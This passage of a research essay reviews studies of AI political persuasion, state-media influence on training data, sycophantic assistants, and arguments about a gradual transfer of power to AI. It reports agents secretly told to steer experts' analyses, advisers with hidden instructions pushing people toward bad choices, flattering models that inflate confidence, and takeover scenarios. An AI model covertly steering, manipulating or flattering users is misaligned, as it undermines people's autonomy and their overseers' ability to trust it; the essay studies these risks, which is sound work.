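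Part of that gap may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded from their analysis 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Such doubters may also be harder to persuade about other things. They were similar to the remaining participants in starting beliefs, age and education, but the researchers couldn't compare every kind of scepticism. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people on a wider range of theories, used almost the same method and found no meaningful difference between the two labels.

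A researcher writing for Tech Policy Press reports another study, in which people changed their beliefs more if they thought the source was a human expert, while thinking it was ChatGPT made no difference. Together, the experiments suggest that people initially distrust an unnamed AI with no known motive far less than a ruling party's newspaper, but they don't show that people reliably trust AI more than humans.

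### Warnings about bias and persuasion

Researchers can make people distrust a source by giving them a reason to suspect its motives. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans for *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). Each participant held at least one view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which argued for the economists' view and was instructed to stay truthful.

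Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second group read that AI models can have biases, which their developers try to correct. The third and fourth groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group also read about the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Democrats in this group saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

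| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with Altman's ties and photograph | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, 22 per cent of those who read this warning abandoned the view entirely, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw a blank screen instead. People who read the warning also wrote more and argued back more. This fits Tomaino's account of why counter-arguing matters, though here people argued with an AI after coming to see it as a political opponent.

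A warning that doesn't mention parties may work even better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants in a few sentences that AI models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

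Across both experiments, the warning reduced opinion change by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the AI would argue, but this did not protect them significantly more. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, so people can apparently suspect an AI of giving politically slanted answers and still trust it with other tasks.

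The tests of the two warnings differed in wording, subject and AI model, so the larger figure doesn't prove that Orchinik and Rand's warning was better. Earlier experiments disagreed about whether disclosing a chatbot's purpose makes it less persuasive. Research on the sleeper effect gives some reason to hope that the protection would last, because these warnings came before the conversation, but neither team followed up with participants, so we don't know whether they would remember the warnings a month later. We also don't know whether the general warning would make people reject accurate information.

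A warning helps most when a person recognises that the conversation has turned to politics. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the psychologist Jacob Teeny, who imagines somebody asking a chatbot about dinner and hearing that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite, a remark few people would think to argue with.

### What people think of campaigns that use AI

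People can also resent the use of AI without resisting its arguments. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that held the opposite position and wanted to contact them. The description varied in whether a person or a chatbot would do the talking and whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade.

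On seven-point scales, people in both the United States and the United Kingdom rated the outreach about 0.6 points less acceptable when it used a chatbot, and their opinions of the organisation behind it fell by about half a point. They were also more likely to say they would avoid the campaign in future. A stated intention to persuade raised people's sense of a threat to their freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom, compared with 0.19 and 0.27 for the use of AI.

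However, AI made no detectable difference to how willing people were to take part in the conversation. They were judging a description, though, and people who receive a real message can ignore it, as most voters did with the chatbots in the midterms. The penalty fell mainly on the campaign's reputation. A party that needs votes has to care about its reputation, but a company that hides its purpose or a government that faces no election may be able to ignore the damage.

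### Whether apparent neutrality would survive a scandal

AI may seem neutral largely because people haven't thought about who controls it. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias. That is changing as politicians argue about AI bias. Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against political bias in models the federal government uses. Some prominent Democrats worry about racial and gender bias in what models write. xAI has admitted that a change to Grok steered it towards a particular political topic.

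Of these experiments, DiGiuseppe and Robison's comes closest to testing a known owner, with a photograph of Altman beside a rival politician. The photograph and the text about his ties reduced persuasion only slightly more than the warning about training data did, and the margins of error overlap heavily. Nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained. But the photograph is only mildly embarrassing. Proof that a company had secretly instructed its assistant to favour its own interests would give users a much better reason for distrust, and they would hear about it repeatedly from journalists, politicians and friends.

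The AI may also have kept some of its influence because it was right. It was defending a view that most economists share, and its evidence could persuade people who distrusted it. A distrusted AI might lose more of its influence if it argued for something false, but this is less certain because people have difficulty telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

A scandal over an AI's political bias would probably protect opponents of the favoured party more than its supporters, because the opponents would distrust the AI. The experiment tested only bias against a participant's own party. Supporters who learned that an AI favoured their party might trust it more, and could then believe claims they would have questioned from a neutral assistant.

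If the exposure came after years of use, people would have taken in the arguments before they had any reason to discount them. The sleeper effect appears most reliably when the arguments come first. People might distrust the assistant after the exposure but keep many of the opinions it had given them, without remembering where those opinions came from. No AI experiment has tested this, but researchers could do so by revealing an AI's hidden instructions only after the conversation, then measuring opinions the same day and again over several weeks.

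In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford expects distrust to limit the damage over time, because people will trust models less if they find made-up facts in them. This depends on people being able to discover the falsehoods. Soviet citizens could check *Pravda* against their own lives and foreign radio, but chatbot users often ask about things they have no other way to check.

### State media in training data

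A government can influence what an AI company's models write without owning the company. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the web, where state media are plentiful and free to read. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the effects in six linked studies, five of them about China.

They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long passages that matched articles the government had scripted or had promoted through an official study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government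 or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

Unlike CulturaX, the training data for commercial models is secret, so Waight and colleagues gave these models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and asked for the rest. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that their training data included state media text.

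To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained Llama 2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on ordinary state news or random Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

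Commercial models showed the pattern this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. The answers had been translated into one language, and the assistants didn't know which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, their choices were close to an even split. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, models also tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language when the country's press was less free. The team later repeated its audits on newer models and found the same pattern.

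The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and text in a country's own language might be more positive about its government for reasons other than state control. Training a small model on extra articles only roughly imitates how companies build large ones. The studies are still consistent enough to make influence through training data the most likely explanation. But they measured what models write, not what readers come to believe, and "more favourable" could mean only a slightly warmer tone.

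The risk is greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles and estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Some developers try to remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains how one multilingual model's developers filtered out Russian state propaganda by website and topic. It also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a Russian network in about a third of their answers.

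Waight and colleagues say models can "launder" a government's message, because the reader no longer sees where it came from. In the harvest example, the party newspaper's report justifies a confidence of 53 per cent. A reader who gets the same report from a chatbot, and trusts the chatbot as she would an independent newspaper, will raise her confidence to 90 per cent, even though the government is no more credible and she may distrust it as much as ever.

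Someone who reads both Chinese and English could ask a chatbot the same question in each language and notice that the answers differ, much as Soviet citizens compared *Pravda* with foreign radio. Companies could remove that difference, for instance by having their models translate every question into English before answering. This might weaken the state's message for people who ask in Chinese, but any slant already in the model's English answers would remain, and users would lose an easy way to detect it.

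## Whether reinforcing existing views could bring people to accept AI rule

Warnings and distrust protect people mainly against an AI that is trying to change their minds. They would offer less protection if nobody's mind had to change. The argument that AI systems could come to rule a population in this way has five steps:

1. Many people already find AI useful and let it make decisions for them.
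2. AI assistants tend to agree with their users.
3. Agreement makes people surer of their views and more trusting of the assistant.
4. People who trust AI don't resist when decisions pass to it gradually.
5. AI systems could therefore come to rule without converting anyone.

Good evidence supports the first two steps, at least for everyday tasks. Experimental results on the third are mixed, and the evidence for the fourth is indirect.

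### Letting an AI decide

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups analyse about 250,000 conversations with its AI, Claude. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). People seem to keep more control over aims than over methods. In coding sessions that Anthropic examined, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20 per cent of the decisions about how to build it.

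People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then had to recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

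*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis that required four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, an analyst could measure a farm's output per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and could count every farm equally or give big producers more weight. For each decision, a coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

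KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, when chance would have produced 50 per cent, and that 60 per cent switched when the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken.

Afterwards, 52 per cent of participants felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. In explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Most recalled their decisions accurately. Nobody suspected that someone had told the agent which side to take.

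A coin flip also decided which recommendation the agent would favour. The agent's support raised the share of participants who made that recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis. If the result is right, people can make the final decision themselves even though the agent's influence on earlier decisions has already largely determined it.

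The participants had good reason to rely on the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The AI also cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake.

### From farm statistics to politics

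Voters would not necessarily follow an AI 86 per cent of the time. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and had no loyalty to either way of measuring a harvest. On 39 per cent of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. People usually come to a political conversation with opinions and party loyalties that their friends share. Kalla's covert chatbot, which argued against opinions that people already held, had hardly any effect in eight weeks.

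The trial also covered only one task, with invented data, and nearly a third of the participants had two years' experience or less. The agent was told to take sides, which an ordinary assistant may not be, but ordinary assistants have leanings too. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91 per cent of test runs. If thousands of analysts used it, it could tilt many of their conclusions the same way.

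Government officials make many decisions like those in the trial, such as how to measure unemployment or whether a hospital funding formula should count patients or districts. Few voters follow these choices, and the officials themselves may have no strong views on them. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how AI would affect public opinion, but better evidence about how AI could come to shape policy while officials still formally approved it.

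Some evidence suggests that AI can also influence people's opinions without their noticing. A column in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which biased AI suggestions shifted participants' attitudes, although most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

### Whether agreement hardens opinions

Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions much more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

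A person can become overconfident in this way without being gullible. Suppose a user thinks she is 60 per cent likely to be right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She believes that an assistant is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong, and she treats each answer as independent evidence. After *n* answers that agree with her, her odds are

$$O_n = 1.5 \times 2^n$$

After three answers the odds are 12 to 1, so she is 92 per cent confident. If the assistant would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, its answers are not evidence and she should still be at 60 per cent. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* summarises a more elaborate model, in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false confidence by talking to a sycophantic AI.

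The best evidence that AI can reinforce existing political views comes from Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed one of four political topics with an AI. Brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while an AI that challenged them had the opposite effects. The sycophantic AI also led people to rate themselves further above average in intelligence, empathy and other qualities.

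The experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* had a different result. Researchers told GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration, while other participants had a conversation that wasn't about politics. Across 1,968 participants, conversations with the AI reduced people's confidence in their views, with effects lasting up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that it could increase that confidence.

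One possible reason is that people already know the arguments for their own side, so an AI can more easily surprise them with arguments against it. Many participants may also have started out too confident to become much more so. Neither explanation makes the third step of the argument more plausible. But an AI might get people to acquiesce without reinforcing their views, because people who have become less sure of their political views may be less willing to protest in defense of them.

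### Flattery with some facts in it

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) helps explain why the results conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Before making a final choice, some discussed the task with an ordinary AI chatbot, some discussed it with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some did not discuss it with anyone.

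The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for the side a person was leaning towards than for the other side, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push these people's choices further apart.

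Even an agreeable chatbot changed some of people's choices, apparently by mentioning things they hadn't considered. It also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than having no conversation.

Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that praises a user's opinion but mentions two good objections may therefore make her view less extreme, and one that leaves out the objections may make it more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann add that standard models had no detectable effect on political attitudes in that study, and models instructed to agree or disagree had one only sometimes. They also note that the experiments on personal conflicts compared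 a sycophantic AI with one that pushed back, so they can't show how an ordinary assistant compares with no AI.

None of these explanations accounts for GPT-4's failure to strengthen opinions when researchers told it to. However, people can take a more extreme position without feeling any surer of it. The experiments also lasted only minutes, whereas some people have talked with the same assistant for years. For now, the evidence suggests that an AI can harden political opinions if its developer designs it to present one side, but that ordinary assistants don't reliably do so.

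Conlon and Schwardmann's result may be less reassuring than it seems. People who had talked with the ordinary chatbot were more confident that they had chosen well, even though it had often moved them away from their first inclination. If a chatbot makes people's choices more alike and makes people more confident in them, whoever controls it may gain more than they would by reinforcing the different opinions people already hold.

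### Trust in an agreeable assistant

The evidence that agreement wins people's approval is stronger. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic models to disagreeable ones, and considered the sycophantic models unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 people explained why they preferred a particular AI adviser. The most common reason, which 31 gave, was that the adviser matched their own thinking, values or choices.

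Competition for customers may keep assistants agreeable without making them ever more so. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and sycophancy didn't increase over time in their comparison of 54 other models.

People can also be satisfied with an assistant that is working against them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, advisers with secret instructions steered people towards bad choices. Nonalgorithmic reports that 76 to 87 per cent of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 87 to 98 per cent for the neutral adviser.

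Influence may not require extra trust. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants moved further towards that ranking when the AI referred to their own circumstances, even though they noticed the personalisation. They didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or competent, so a survey of trust in AI could miss a growing influence on people's decisions.

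The argument also has a gap, because an assistant that only agreed with its users would leave their views unchanged, or perhaps more firmly held. To bring someone to accept AI rule, it would have to agree with her about most things, then argue for something she didn't already support. The agent in the farming trial led people without months of flattery beforehand, and the sycophantic chatbots didn't steer people toward any particular view. We don't know whether people who came to trust an assistant because it agreed with them about recipes, work and quarrels would also follow it on who should govern.

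### What people already think of AI

Reinforcement can strengthen only views people already hold, and in the United States many of those views are hostile to AI rule. Sixty-four per cent of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent think the pace is about right and 8 per cent think it is too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In another poll, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

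An assistant that agreed with people who oppose AI rule would strengthen their opposition. Nazi radio had its largest effects where antisemitism was long established, but an AI has no comparable tradition of wanting machines to govern to draw on.

In a referendum, reinforcement would also have to work almost entirely through turnout. Suppose everyone who thinks AI is developing too fast opposes giving AI systems authority, and everyone else supports it. That makes 64 opponents and 35 supporters in every 100 adults. If half the opponents voted, more than 91 per cent of the supporters would have to vote to beat them. Actual support could be even lower, since someone can be happy with the pace of AI development and still want humans in charge.

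Many people have mixed feelings about AI, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances in AI but worried about jobs, and that they want to slow development without stopping it. An assistant could encourage the optimism and say little about the worry. Each statement might sound like agreement to the user, but choosing which feelings to encourage would be a form of persuasion, like choosing true but misleading facts in the conspiracy experiments.

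Opinions about AI may also be easier to change than opinions about older issues. Concern about AI crosses party lines, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at handling it, so party labels would give voters little guidance. Support for AI rule could therefore grow. But if it grew among people who now want humans in control, those people would have been converted, and the argument was that reinforcing existing views would be enough.

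The polls may still overstate how much people would resist AI rule. Some of those who fear for human survival must also use AI chatbots. If their fear is a reflective belief in Mercier's sense, it could decide how they vote but have little effect on whether they let an assistant handle their taxes, choose a school or apply for jobs on their behalf.

### Flattering everyone differently

Agreement could also divide a public instead of uniting it. Let *x* be a person's support for AI rule on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that agreement moves everyone away from the midpoint by a share *k* of their distance from it:

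$$x' = 50 + (1+k)(x-50)$$

If average support is 40, the standard deviation is 20 and *k* is 0.1, the average falls to 39 and the standard deviation rises to 22. Supporters become keener and opponents more hostile, but AI rule loses support overall because there were more opponents to begin with.

If conversations bring people together, as they did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, *k* is negative. With *k* at −0.2, average support rises to 42 and the standard deviation falls to 16. Opposition softens, but hardly anyone crosses the midpoint. The formula assumes that everyone moves towards or away from 50, whereas an AI might draw people towards whatever answer it usually gives, which developers influence when they train the AI.

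AI can bring opinions closer together when it argues. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots reduced polarisation over the Ukraine war and immigration. In the first of his two experiments, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted a month. Someone who wanted a united public would probably do better with an AI that argued for one position than with one that told everyone they were right.

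But a divided public isn't necessarily safe from AI rule. People who disagree about whether AI is a threat will find it harder to organise against it, and in threshold models a protest can fail because a few people are unsure that others will join. Division would then help a ruler who needed only acquiescence, though it wouldn't create committed supporters.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) suggests that people may also go along with AI when they dislike the result. In some of its experimental conditions, participants were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI. But in groups with a high share of AI agents, they became most willing to adopt AI-written wording where they were least satisfied with the group's consensus. Adopting a phrase is much less serious than accepting a government, however.

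### Whether a gradual transfer needs people's trust

The fourth step assumes that people could stop decisions passing to AI but won't because they trust it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that doesn't depend on trust. In their account, governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces those contributions, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose the means to make them do so. Current incentives could produce this outcome without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI abilities.

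Each decision along the way could look sensible. A company that automates its accounts saves money, and its competitors have to follow. An official who consults an AI may write better reports, much as the analysts in the farming trial did better work. A population could distrust AI the whole time and still lose influence, because refusing to use it would harm each person or company more than it helped.

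This process might not continue for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* also applies its objection about uninterrupted AI progress to a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Public opposition, for example, could interrupt that progress. People who lose their jobs to AI can still vote, at least at first, and Ortutay and Sanders report that the data centres AI needs had already become an issue in major races before the 2026 midterms.

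Opposition doesn't automatically change policy. Although 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of how President Trump handles AI, he has resisted calls to slow its development because he fears China would gain an advantage. International competition is one reason a gradual transfer of power to AI might continue even if most people oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing it would take regulation and international coordination.

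Attitudes toward AI probably matter most while people can still act on them. If people trust AI then, they may not use their votes or their work to set limits, and later opposition could come too late. Once AI systems could run an economy and a police force without human help, they might not need anyone's trust. The fourth step is therefore more plausible as an explanation of why people might fail to limit AI in time than of how AI would keep power.

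There is a little evidence about how often people already let AI override their own judgement. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found signs of distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Anthropic says that AI's influence is helpful in the vast majority of personal conversations. These rates cover cases in which one person's judgement seemed compromised, so they would miss a slow transfer of control to AI in which each decision to rely on it was reasonable.

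In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes plans for "agency audits", which would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. He writes down his own ideas before consulting an AI because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An audit could take the same precaution with officials by recording their views before they consulted an AI and comparing them with what they later decided. Asking the officials afterwards would be less reliable, since most of the analysts in the farming trial explained their decisions without mentioning the AI.
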